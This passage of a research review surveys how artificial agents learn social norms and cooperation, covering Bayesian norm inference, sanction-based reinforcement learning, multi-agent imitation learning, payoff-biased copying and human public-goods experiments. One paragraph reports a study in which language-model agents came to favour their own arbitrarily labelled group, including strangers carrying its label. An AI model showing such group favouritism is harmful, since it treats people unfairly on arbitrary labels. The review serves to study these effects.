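Groups of three novices, one in each role, could also settle on norms without any experts. Each novice began with a belief of 0.05 in each of the 68 candidate norms, so it started by trying out three or four at a time on average. When one agent happened to obey a norm, the others became more confident in it and more likely to obey it, which made the first agent more confident too. By step 300, the groups had converged on some shared norms.

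This convergence depends on each learner assuming that the others already know the norms, although they may be obeying a rule only because they drew it at random or saw another agent try it. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when agents start with conflicting norms, because none of the three was initially committed to any norm.

Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, studied such conflicts in people. They taught 1,348 participants procedures for choosing parking spaces in pairs, where partners got a discount for picking different spaces of the same colour and paid heavily for picking the same space. When partners who had learned different procedures could not talk, they tended to simplify the procedures or lose them, and the simplified versions always favoured one partner. A chance to talk halfway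 through largely prevented this. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents have no such way to discover that they disagree.

### Learning norms from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained all their agents together by model-free reinforcement learning, without experts or a list of rules. An agent could zap a neighbour with a beam that froze it for 25 steps, and a neighbour hit again soon afterwards lost 10 points. Whenever one agent had another in range, every agent could learn what the first had seen and whether it had fired.

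Each agent used this public record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. An agent received a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it didn't. Agents therefore had a built-in incentive to punish as the group did, while their incentive to comply came from the punishment.

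One test involved 16 agents that planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grew faster the more common that colour was, so the group did best by concentrating on one. But half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Across 20 runs, agents with the classifier concentrated more on a single colour than agents without it, and earned more reward even after losing some to punishment. Most of the change in planting happened in the first 100 million steps.

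Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than model-free learning. Three hundred steps is more than five orders of magnitude below 100 million, but the two learners had different tasks. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents also had to learn, from images, how to find food, plant and punish while a norm took shape among them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's novice could already plan, knew what the others wanted, and joined a group whose norms were on its list of possible norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not run a model-free learner in their own environment.

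*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community that follows a hidden, arbitrary rule and visibly marks anyone who breaks it. A model-free learner trained separately on each rule for a million steps completed its task without a violation in 8% to 13% of tests, depending on its network. The best language model did so in 55% of tests after 200 steps. In layouts new to both, the language model's success rate fell to 51% and the model-free learner's fell to 2%. This suggests that a stated rule transfers more easily than a set of habits. But the language model had also been trained extensively beforehand, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning about rules.

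The language models also learned differently from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's novice. They improved most after breaking the rule themselves, less after seeing others punished, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a mistaken belief while other agents made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and revised the belief only after its own move was penalised.

### What makes the learner fast, and what keeps it compliant

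Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not remove the learner's advantages one at a time, so the contribution of each has to be judged from the equations and from comparisons between conditions. The list of norms probably speeds up learning the most, because the novice only has to choose among 68 ready-made rules, which always include the right ones. If the residents followed a rule not on the list, such as avoiding any patch that another agent had picked in the last 20 steps, the novice could at best accept a few listed rules that happened to fit.

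Full observability also gives the novice more evidence, since with three experienced agents it sees 900 actions in 300 steps. The closest evidence on a narrower view comes from Vinitsky and colleagues. When their agents could learn only from punishments they had observed directly, the group still earned more reward than without the classifier, but less than with the public record.

The assumption of shared norms also speeds up learning, because each resident's behaviour counts as evidence for the same rule. Prohibitions, which all five other agents demonstrated, passed between generations much faster than role-specific obligations. But the assumption can mislead the novice when the group is divided. Suppose half the residents leave thin patches alone, while the other half follow a different rule and strip thin patches half the time. With the probabilities from the worked example, the novice's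 belief in the norm falls on average when more than about 22% of the choices it sees are violations. In this group about 27% would be violations, so the novice would conclude that there was no norm about thin patches, although half the group was following one. At least 63% of the residents would have to follow the norm for the novice's belief in it to grow.

The same calculation shows how the learner would respond to defectors. If a novice watched six residents, each with the same number of chances to strip a patch, its belief in the norm would narrowly hold if one of them always did so, but would fall if two did. The novice would then stop complying, and its own violations would weaken the next newcomer's belief. The experienced agents would not be affected, but only because they start with a belief of exactly 1, which no evidence can lower.

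Belief alone does not make the learner comply. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so an agent will cooperate only if its belief in the norm multiplied by its violation cost is at least 2. With a violation cost of 3, it must be at least two thirds sure of the norm, and with a cost of 1 or none, it will defect even if it is certain. The violation cost makes cooperation stable by changing what the agent wants, whereas a tit-for-tat partner does so by changing the consequences of defecting. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that getting agents to comply is less of a problem with machines, because designers can often build them to want to, but note that sanctions become important when nobody controls the other agents' motives.

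Vinitsky and colleagues' method does not need a built-in motive to comply, so a newcomer without one should still learn to avoid being zapped. They did not test this, because all their agents trained together. Their norms also depended on the record of punishment, and this dependence could undermine them. In a version of Clean Up, they had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's return rose early and then fell. Once nobody committed an offence, the classifier had no recent examples of it and may have stopped predicting the group's disapproval. A Bayesian learner doesn't have this problem, since continued compliance adds to its confidence.

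### Harmful and pointless norms

The posterior does not measure whether a norm is beneficial. If anything, the method favours norms that require larger sacrifices, because giving up a large reward is stronger evidence of a norm than giving up a small one. If residents refused ripe apples of a certain colour for no reason, a novice that joined them could learn that taboo faster than a rule that protected the orchard but required a smaller sacrifice. With a high enough violation cost, the novice would also follow the taboo.

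Several norms that emerged among novices without experts had no evident use. In 8 of the 13 runs, agents came to believe that they must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and in 6 runs they came to believe that they must not move when facing east. (The paper prints these frequencies as 0.61% and 0.46%, but they match fractions of 13 runs.) A useful norm, that egalitarians should clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, also emerged in 8 runs. In the berry environment, some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early planting and punishment happened to favour it.

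*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) addresses the problem by adding an outside check on the rules that agents infer and by drawing the candidate rules from real medical protocols. Whoever lists the candidates and does the checking then decides which norms are good, rather than the learner.

A rule with no direct benefit can still be useful. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that could eat poisonous berries whose effects appeared only later. A taboo on the poisonous berries, enforced by punishment, helped the agents learn to avoid them. Adding a second taboo, on harmless berries, helped them learn to enforce and obey both rules faster and more reliably during the middle stages of training. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) presents a formal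 model in which groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs, provided that following those rules doesn't itself reduce an agent's payoff. Standing still whenever one faces east does reduce it, so these results don't justify every norm that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents invented.

A learner may also mistake one agent's habit for a norm. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed language-model newcomers in groups that refused to share answers with anyone who broke a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol in each message. The newcomers copied the residents' personal quirks along with the rule. They kept doing so under a word limit, when quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering used up much of the limit, and both their accuracy and their compliance fell steeply. The assumption of shared norms should help, because the other residents would keep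 breaking any supposed rule that was really one agent's habit. It would not help if the group had only one cleaner, whose habits would look the same as norms for cleaners.

That assumption makes matters worse when the whole group follows a harmful norm. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave language-model agents invented histories of how two arbitrarily named groups had shared points. Agents that had seen equal sharing showed almost no favouritism, while those that had seen their own group favour the other group did so too. Earlier, when agents built up their own histories of play, most models came to favour their own group, including strangers who carried its label.

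Following such a norm can also keep agents from discovering evidence against it. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024), a market agent learned to use other agents' group labels to predict whether they would bring wood or stone to sell. If the market agent formed this expectation before it had learned about individual skills, the other agents could start to behave as it expected, and it then could not discover what each of them did best. A Bayesian novice that joined such a market would become more certain of the norm because it would see nearly every agent comply.

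Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect better norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which ones they follow. An agent that drops any rule that does not benefit it would soon move freely while facing east, but it might also pick the last apple in a patch.

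## How skilled, informed and complete the expert's example must be

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's novice doubted the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner because the farmer so often failed to pay. Learning from an expert usually depends on five assumptions: the expert is competent, the novice can observe it, it pursues a goal the novice shares, its behaviour stays stable long enough to learn from, and its example covers the situations the novice will meet.

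The experiments on competence, visibility and goals use skilled experts in navigation tasks, so they measure skill. The research on coverage is mostly mathematical, but it is relevant to cooperation because a group that always cooperates never shows a newcomer how to respond to a defector.

### An expert that makes mistakes

Ndousse and colleagues trained novices with the prediction loss in Goal Cycle, some alongside near-optimal experts and others alongside imperfect ones. The novices with imperfect experts still did better than agents trained alone, but only one of five seeds outscored its experts. Most seeds with near-optimal experts did so, probably four of five. If the experts' skill made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in ten, so this comparison is weak evidence about how much skill matters. The agents trained alone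 were also easy to beat, since they all stopped after one goal.

In Goal Cycle, the novice can cope with a fallible expert fairly easily, because the expert's colour shows when it has made a mistake and the novice receives a penalty for following the expert into a wrong goal. Both signals give the novice a reason to follow selectively, which Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent lacked.

Mistakes in cooperation may be harder to notice, because a careless resident that takes the last apple in a patch isn't penalized immediately, and neither is a novice that copies it.

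### An expert that knows something the novice does not

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) placed a novice and an expert in a two-room grid with a goal in one of eight corners. The goal's location changed every episode, and the expert always knew where it was. The novice used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with no auxiliary loss. It earned reward only for reaching the goal, and the expert's presence did not affect that reward or the novice's movements.

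In the first experiments, the novice saw the whole grid from above. When this view included the goal, novices with and without an expert learned equally fast and ended up equally good. When the researchers hid the goal, the two groups performed about equally well early in training, but the novices with an expert later did clearly better. A lone novice that checks eight equally likely corners in a fixed order visits 4.5 of them on average. If it sees which room the expert enters, four corners remain and the average falls to 2.5. If it follows the expert to the goal, it visits only one.

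Unlike plain PPO novices in Goal Cycle, these novices learned to use an expert without a prediction loss, probably because they could find the goal by chance on their own. They were already earning rewards, so the algorithm could connect those rewards with the expert's movements.

In a second set of experiments, the novice saw only a window about the size of one room, so it also had to keep the expert in view. The expert made no difference in a single room, but in two rooms it helped when the goal was hidden. On larger maps, novices with an expert matched or slightly beat lone novices that could see the goal whenever it was inside their window. The expert's route gave the novice some information about goals that were still out of sight.

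These novices had learned to find the expert, stay close and follow it to the goal. This worked on a new map with nine rooms without further training. But when Borsa and colleagues took the expert away, the novice went only to goals it could already see, and otherwise waited in its starting room. To break this dependence, they hid the expert a quarter of the time, then half, then three quarters, and finally all of the time. The novice could then do the task alone, as Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent could after training with expert dropout.

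An expert can be useful without private information. The experts in Goal Cycle knew no more than the novices at the start of an episode, but they were willing to risk losing reward on a guess and could remember the result. In both tasks the expert supplied something the novice could not easily get for itself. Residents of the orchard may have less of this to offer, because a newcomer can see a sparse patch as well as they can. The newcomer may not know that an emptied patch stays bare, but it would learn this faster by watching a free rider than by watching a resident that never empties one.

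### An expert with other goals or other abilities

A novice that copies an expert's actions takes on the expert's goals along with its skill. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011; first published in 2003), the novice instead learns what is possible in the environment by watching how the expert moves from state to state, then uses its own reward to work out what is worth doing. It does not need to know which actions the expert took or what the expert wanted.

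A model-based learner normally estimates the value of a state *s* from its own reward there, *R*(*s*), and from where it expects its actions to lead. Implicit imitation adds one more option, which is to do whatever the expert does in that state:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\left\{\max_a \sum_{s'} P_{\text{nov}}(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),\ \ \sum_{s'} P_{\text{exp}}(s' \mid s)\,V(s')\right\}.$$

Here $P_{\text{nov}}$ is the novice's estimate of where each of its own actions leads, and $P_{\text{exp}}$ is the fraction of the expert's observed moves from *s* that led to *s′*. If the novice can do everything the expert does, the second option is identical to one of its own actions, so it adds nothing once the novice knows what its actions do. It helps early on, when the novice has little experience of each of many states and actions, while the expert has repeated the same route.

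Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the next square on the expert's route has a value of 1 to the novice, and the other squares nearby have a value of 0. A novice that has never moved from *s* might assume that any action is equally likely to leave it in any of nine squares, *s* and its eight neighbours. Its own estimate of the value of *s* is then 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. If it has seen the expert reach the valuable square 90% of the time, its estimate from the expert's moves is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The novice still has to discover which action gets it there, but the higher estimate favours going to *s* and trying. If the next square on the expert's route also had a value of 0 to the novice, both estimates would be 0.

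In a maze on a 25-by-25 grid, where the shortest route took 133 steps, a novice using this method needed about 20,000 steps to learn a reliable way to the goal, compared with about 200,000 for a learner without an expert. The novice can misjudge a state where it has rarely or never seen the expert, so Price and Boutilier make it use the expert's estimate only when that estimate has more evidence behind it than the novice's own.

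In another maze, the expert and the novice had different goals. The novice could reach its goal by a long, safe route or by a shortcut lined with squares that sent it back to the start. The expert regularly used the shortcut on its way to a different destination. Novices and solo learners both found the long route first. The novices then found the shortcut as well and reached the goal almost twice as often. In a further experiment, a novice combined parts of two experts' routes, although neither expert travelled from the novice's starting point to the novice's goal.

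The expert's and the novice's goals can differ only so much. In mazes where their best routes diverged over longer stretches, the novice had to explore more to find its own. If exploration fades too quickly, the novice may settle for the expert's route even though a better one exists.

A more serious failure can occur when the expert and the novice have different abilities. In one test the expert could move north, south, east and west, while the novice could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. The novice saw the expert step east toward the goal, gave the square the expert had left a high value, and kept returning there to attempt a move it could not make. It did worse than a learner with no expert. In Price and Boutilier's solution, the novice compares the expert's move with each of its own and disregards the expert in that square once it is confident that none matches.

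A novice that disregards the expert can also give up too early. In another test, the expert crossed a river three squares wide, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in it. A novice that could not copy the step into the river concluded that the move was impossible and stayed on the near side. A novice that first searched at random for a detour of a few steps got across and learned the route. The learner without an expert found the goal in only one of ten runs.

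The method is safe for a novice with different goals because the novice never adopts the expert's goals, but this also means it would not adopt the expert's restraint. Price and Boutilier also restrict the method to environments where no agent's actions affect another agent's progress or reward, which rules out the orchard and every other social dilemma.

### An expert that changes its behaviour

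Borsa and colleagues also explain why an expert should hold still. They divide what the novice observes into a part it can control, $s_c$, and a part it cannot, $s_n$, which includes the expert. If the expert ignores the novice and follows a fixed policy $\pi_e$, then

$$P(s_c', s_n' \mid s_c, s_n, a) = P(s_c' \mid s_c, a)\; P^{\pi_e}(s_n' \mid s_n).$$

The novice then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with some extra information. Its best policy is at least as good as it would be without the expert, because it can always ignore that information. If the expert changes its policy, the last factor changes, and what the novice has learned about the expert's movements may become false. For example, an expert that began to inspect an empty room before going to the goal would mislead the novices that follow it.

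Implicit imitation is less fragile. Suppose an expert moved from a square to a state worth 1 on fifty occasions, then changed its route and moved to a state worth 0.5 on another fifty. The novice averages these to 0.75, which understates what it could get by taking the old route. As long as the novice can make both moves, the average cannot exceed the value of the better one, so the expert's change of route makes the information less useful but not misleading.

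The equation above also fails for a tit-for-tat expert, this time because the expert reacts to what the novice does. But the expert's rule stays the same, so the novice can still learn it.

### An expert that never has to retaliate

Suppose a developer records two tit-for-tat experts playing the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Neither expert defects first, so every recording consists of ten rounds of mutual cooperation. The developer trains a clone on these recordings. They contain no examples of an expert responding to a defection, so the simplest rule that fits them is to always cooperate. Two clones that follow this rule earn 30 each, the same as the experts.

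A partner that always defects earns 50 against the clone. Against tit for tat, it would earn 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, which is less than the 30 it could have earned by cooperating. The clone looks perfect when compared with the recordings, but unlike the experts, it gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give a general account of this problem. Their learner is a coordinator, such as a navigation app, that recommends actions to a group after studying an earlier coordinator's recommendations. The value gap is the most that any agent loses, compared with its reward under the expert, when everyone follows the learner. It is zero for the clones. Regret measures the incentive to deviate. If $J_i(\sigma)$ is agent *i*'s total reward when everyone follows σ, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$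 is its reward when it alone deviates in the way $\phi_i$, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i}\,\bigl[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\bigr].$$

The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. The experts' regret is 2, because a partner that knows the game lasts ten rounds can defect in the last one, when tit for tat can no longer respond, and earn 32 instead of 30. The clones' regret is 50 − 30 = 20, so the regret gap is 18. In a game of *N* rounds the gap would be 2*N* − 2, so the exploitation gets worse as the game gets longer.

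Tang and colleagues locate the problem by splitting a deviating agent's gain into three parts. For the constant defector, the gain from exploiting the clone is

$$50 - 30 = (50 - 14) + (14 - 30) + (30 - 30).$$

The last part compares the experts with the clones when everyone cooperates, and it is already zero because the copying is accurate. The middle part is what a defector would lose against the experts. The first part, 36, depends entirely on what the clone does after a defection, which the recordings don't show. Tang and colleagues construct a game to prove that the regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the game even when a learner exactly matches the frequency of every action in every state.

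A clone trained on these recordings need not be exploitable either. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) analyses a clone that chooses at random in any state missing from its data. If the state is the pair of moves in the previous round, this clone cooperates half the time after a defection, so a constant defector earns 5 in the first round and an average of 3 per round after that.

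| Opponent | Reward for always cooperating | Reward for always defecting | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat expert | 30 | 14 | 32 |
| Clone that always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Clone that acts at random in unfamiliar states | 30 | 32 | 32 |

With these payoffs, a partner happens to have no more to gain against the random clone than against tit for tat. The random clone and the clone that always cooperates both fit the recordings perfectly. They differ because of the developer's choice of learning method, and a neural network trained only on cooperative rounds seems more likely to behave like the second clone.

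### Filling in the missing situations

More recordings of the same kind would not help. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from fixed recordings, there is a game in which the incentive to deviate stays large, even with unlimited recordings and complete knowledge of how the environment works. Their proof is for two players with opposed interests, so it concerns exploitability rather than cooperation. They explain the result by comparing how often each state would come up if one player switched to its best reply with how often it comes up in the recordings. If a deviation leads to a state absent from the recordings, the ratio of the two frequencies is infinite, and so is their bound on the damage.

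One solution is to have the experts visit every state. Suppose each tit-for-tat expert defects by accident on 1% of its moves. A slip in any of the first nine rounds provokes a visible response, and at least one of those 18 moves is a slip in about 17% of games. After a slip the two experts take turns retaliating, so a single game can contain several examples. Rare states remain a problem, because Tang and colleagues show that the guaranteed upper bound on the regret gap for straightforward copying is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest state. MALICE, their method for experts that visit every state, avoids this dependence by giving more weight to errors in the states that a deviating agent would reach. Recordings in which someone exploits the experts would also show how they respond to defection, much as the juvenile cleaner fish could learn from watching an adult cheat.

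The other solution is to ask the expert. Tang and colleagues' BLADES method simulates the ways an agent could deviate and asks the expert what it would recommend in the resulting states. For the tit-for-tat clone, asking what to do after a partner defects would be enough. Freihaut and colleagues point out that the number of possible deviations grows exponentially with the number of states, which makes both methods impractical in larger games.

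Their own algorithms avoid going through all the deviations but may ask many questions. Halving the incentive to deviate that the developer will accept multiplies the guaranteed number of questions by 16 for an algorithm that needs a separate program to compute best replies, and by 256 for one that doesn't. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) reports that later work by the same group has reduced this to the rate for ordinary copying, at which halving the accepted incentive multiplies the data by four. The paper also observes that most experiments in the field make strong assumptions or study only cooperative settings.

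Social learning has an advantage over learning from recordings because a novice that shares an environment with a live expert can defect and see how the expert responds. But this gives the novice a reason to cooperate with that expert, not to retaliate against defectors, so it may end up as exploitable as the clone trained on recordings.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) show in *Matching Multiple Experts* that if the experts are in a Nash equilibrium and visit every state, a learner that matches how often they take each action in each state recovers their policies, which leaves no player an incentive to deviate. Matching only how often the experts visit each state does not guarantee this. In a three-state game in which two players share every reward, the expert pair earns an average of 2/3 per step, while another pair visits each state as often as the experts do but loses 1 per step. With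 a discount factor of 0.99, one player in the second pair could gain at least 167 by changing its actions.

Bergerault and colleagues also give a guarantee that does not require the experts to visit every state, provided each expert's policy is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. The incentive to deviate then shrinks in proportion to the copying error. This guarantee is little help with cooperation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the dominant choice is to defect, in the stag hunt neither choice is dominant, and tit for tat works only because the best move depends on how the partner will respond.

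A small regret gap also doesn't show that the agents cooperate. If the developer had recorded two experts that always defect, neither of their perfect clones would have a reason to deviate, but each would earn 10 over ten rounds instead of the 30 it would earn if both cooperated.

### Imperfect examples of good conduct

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about incomplete examples. They want agents to acquire virtues, meaning stable habits of behaviour that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. They suggest that agents could learn these socially from human demonstrations, selected datasets or simple hand-written teachers. These exemplars need not be fully virtuous or able to do the task, as long as they give rough guidance, such as to avoid clearly harmful actions or respect local norms. The learner would then refine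 this guidance by interacting with others.

The tit-for-tat clone shows how learning from rough examples could go wrong. "Cooperate with your partner" is roughly the right guidance, but a learner that met only cooperators would never find out that it should also retaliate against defection. Playing with defectors would teach it this, but if it were refining its behaviour for its own reward, it might then stop cooperating altogether. Whether rough examples are enough probably depends on which partners the learner meets while refining its behaviour.

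Ghasemi and Crowley propose to test whether a habit lasts by swapping the agent's partners and by flipping its incentives. The first test needs a careful definition of success. If success means continuing to cooperate, a clone that always cooperates would pass, even though it would keep cooperating with a constant defector for ten rounds and earn nothing. Tit for tat would stop after one round, which is the correct result if the habit being tested is conditional cooperation, a habit the clone never had.

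A change of incentives would be a hard test for one of the methods they recommend, affinity-based reinforcement learning. It subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, equal to a weight λ times the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a virtuous model. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative partner and a model that always cooperates, an agent that gains *g* by defecting does best to cooperate with probability

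$$p = 1 - \frac{g}{2\lambda},$$

or never, if this is negative. With λ at 4 and the usual gain of 2, it cooperates 75% of the time. If the gain doubles to 4, it cooperates half the time, and at 8 it stops. The penalty makes the agent give up some reward, but its cooperation still falls steadily as the temptation rises.

Ghasemi and Crowley present a research agenda and report no experiments of their own. The results they cite for affinity-based learning come from a simplified single-agent game, which has no partners to swap.

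## Copying the most successful agent when free riding pays

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the experts in advance. Otherwise, a novice needs some sign of who is worth copying, and the obvious one is high earnings. This sign is reliable in a navigation task, where an agent that collects many rewards has probably learned the route, but the highest earner in a social dilemma may be a free rider. This section covers evidence about cooperation rather than skill. The learners copy the highest earner, or sometimes the majority or the agents others admire.

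### The logit copying rule

Payoff-biased copying needs a rule that turns a difference in earnings into a chance of switching. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use a common one, the logit rule. Agent *i* meets a randomly chosen agent *k*, compares their average payoffs $\bar{P}_i$ and $\bar{P}_k$, and adopts *k*'s strategy with probability

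$$\Pr(i \leftarrow k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\delta(\bar{P}_k-\bar{P}_i)\right)}.$$

The number δ sets how much earnings affect the choice to copy. If both agents earn the same, agent *i* copies the other with probability 0.5. When δ is 1, it copies an agent that earns 1 more with probability 0.73 and one that earns 1 less with probability 0.27. As δ grows, agents almost always copy better earners and almost never copy worse ones.

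Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by a larger amount *b*, and that the population is well mixed, meaning any agent is equally likely to meet any other. If a share *x* of the agents cooperate, a cooperator's average payoff is *bx* − *c* and a defector's is *bx*. Defectors always average *c* more because both types receive help equally often, but only cooperators lose *c* by giving it.

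Let each agent have one chance to copy per unit of time, on average. In a share *x*(1 − *x*) of these chances, a defector looks at a cooperator, and in an equal share a cooperator looks at a defector. The share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta c}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta c}}\right] = -x(1-x)\tanh\left(\frac{\delta c}{2}\right).$$

The first fraction is the chance that the defector switches and the second is the chance that the cooperator does. The second is larger whenever cooperation has a cost, so *x* always falls. The logarithm of the odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), falls at the constant rate tanh(δ*c*/2). A fall from 90% cooperators to 10% takes the odds from 9 to 1/9, which lowers their logarithm by 2 ln 9, or 4.39. With δ and *c* both at 1, the rate is 0.462, so the fall takes about 9.5 units of time. With δ at 0.1 it takes about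 88, and even with a very large δ it takes 4.4.

The benefit *b* does not appear in the equation, so with *c* at 1, cooperation disappears just as quickly when *b* is 10 as when *b* is 2. This holds even though, when *b* is 10, the average agent earns 8.1 if 90% cooperate and only 0.9 if 10% do. Each agent that switches to defection earns more by switching, but everyone who might have met it as a cooperator loses.

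Experts that never copy anyone can slow this down but can't reverse it unless there are many of them. Suppose a share *q* of the population always cooperates and the rest follow the logit rule. Setting the gains and losses among the flexible agents equal shows that the share of the population made up of flexible cooperators settles at

$$\frac{q}{e^{\delta c}-1},$$

or at 1 − *q* if that is smaller. With δ and *c* at 1, experts making up 10% of the population keep only another 5.8% cooperating. They have to make up at least 63% before all the others join them. If the experts then leave, cooperation is safe only until the first defector appears, because defectors again earn *c* more.

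The same rule works better in the stag hunt. Once stag hunters exceed three quarters of the population, they earn more than hare hunters, so high earnings are a sign of cooperation, and copying the top earners leads the whole group to hunt stag.

### When agents copy only their neighbours

Cooperation can spread when agents interact locally. Agents that copy their neighbours come to resemble them, so cooperators end up next to one another and receive more help than defectors do. Whether this extra help outweighs what cooperators give up by helping depends on how many neighbours each agent has and which agents it compares when it reconsiders its strategy.

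Suppose each agent has *k* neighbours and plays with all of them, so a cooperator loses *kc* in total and gives *b* to each neighbour. From time to time, a randomly chosen agent replaces its strategy with a neighbour's, favouring neighbours that earn more and ignoring its own earnings. Biologists call this rule death-birth updating, because it also describes neighbours competing to fill the place of an individual that has died.

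Take two neighbours of the agent that is about to switch, one a cooperator and the other a defector. Both get the same from the switching agent, so only their other *k* − 1 neighbours can make a difference. In a large network, if earnings have only a slight influence on copying, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among these than the defector has. It therefore receives *b* more and pays *kc* more, and it is the better earner if

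$$\frac{b}{c} > k.$$

Ohtsuki and colleagues published this condition in 2006. On a square lattice, where each agent has four neighbours, cooperation spreads under death-birth updating if the benefit is more than four times the cost.

The condition does not hold for the logit rule, under which the switching agent compares a neighbour's earnings with its own. When a defector compares itself with a cooperating neighbour, the cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, which is worth *b*. But the defector also receives *b* from this cooperator and gives nothing back. These amounts cancel, so the cooperator earns less by its cost, *kc*, however large the benefit is. An agent that chooses in proportion to earnings, as in death-birth updating, but counts its own strategy among the options falls between these two cases.

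| How an agent reconsiders its strategy | Cooperation spreads if | With *b* = 5, *c* = 1, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among its neighbours' strategies | *b*/*c* > *k* | Yes |
| Chooses among its neighbours' strategies and its own | *b*/*c* > *k* + 2 | No |
| Compares itself with one neighbour by the logit rule | Never | No |

All three results assume that the network is large and that earnings only slightly influence copying, and the threshold also shifts if agents sometimes learn by trial and error instead. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) note more generally in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* that the results of spatial models depend largely on details such as the type of network and how strategies change. A developer who wanted cooperation to spread through copying would therefore have to control both who meets whom and which comparisons agents make.

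People don't seem to update their strategies in a way that would let networks help them cooperate. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the decisions of 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice. In 15 groups the players kept the same neighbours, and in 10 groups the neighbours changed after every interaction. The players' strategy updating did not promote cooperation, and people in such experiments have cooperated substantially less than the spatial models predict.

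### Showing people what successful players did

In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) tested whether information about others makes people more or less cooperative. Participants played a public-goods game, in which each group member chose how much to contribute, from 0 to 20 units, to a fund that benefited the whole group. The researchers varied what participants learned about others between rounds, including how much others contributed and how successful they were.

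In Burton-Chellew and colleagues' experiment, social information never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Contributions were lowest when participants could see what successful individuals had done. Participants preferred copying these individuals, who contributed less, to copying the most common behavior. In every treatment with information, the median contribution fell below 3 units by the final round, and in five of the eight social-learning treatments it reached zero. The condition without information had 288 participants, but each social-learning treatment had only 24, so the overall pattern is better established than the ranking of any two treatments.

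Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, let people choose what information to look at, rather than controlling what they saw, and then grouped them by their choices. In the first part, 200 participants, mostly students, played four kinds of task in groups of five, for 20 rounds each. One of the tasks was a social dilemma. Before each decision, participants could pay a small fee to see up to four pieces of information from the previous round. They could choose to see the decisions of all four groupmates, or both the decisions and the payoffs of two of them.

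These two patterns made up 86.7% of all requests, and many people kept to one of them. Of the 145 participants who asked for information at least once in each of the three social tasks, 69 mainly looked at decisions in all three and 23 at success. A month later, the researchers brought back 160 of the participants and formed 16 groups that looked at decisions, 8 that looked at success and 8 mixed groups.

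In the social dilemma, the groups that looked at decisions cooperated significantly more than the groups that looked at success (P = 0.013), so they earned more. The mixed groups fell in between. Since the researchers sorted people by habit rather than at random, the groups might also have differed in other ways, such as in generosity. But their cooperation rates were almost the same, at 36% and 35%, in the first round, before anyone had seen information about others. A simulation using simplified versions of the two learning styles also reproduced the gap.

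Copying the most successful agent can make defection look more profitable than it is, whether or not anyone is generous. In the supplement, van den Berg and colleagues give a cooperator 60*p* − 20 points and a defector 60*p* in the first part, plus random noise, where *p* is the share of the group that cooperates. They multiplied these values by 1.5 in the second part. With the first-part values, a defector earns 20 points more than a cooperator in the same group. But a cooperator that switches to defection also lowers *p* by one fifth, which reduces its payoff by 12 points, so it gains only 8. Someone who judges defection by the earnings of defectors therefore estimates its advantage at 2.5 times the actual gain.

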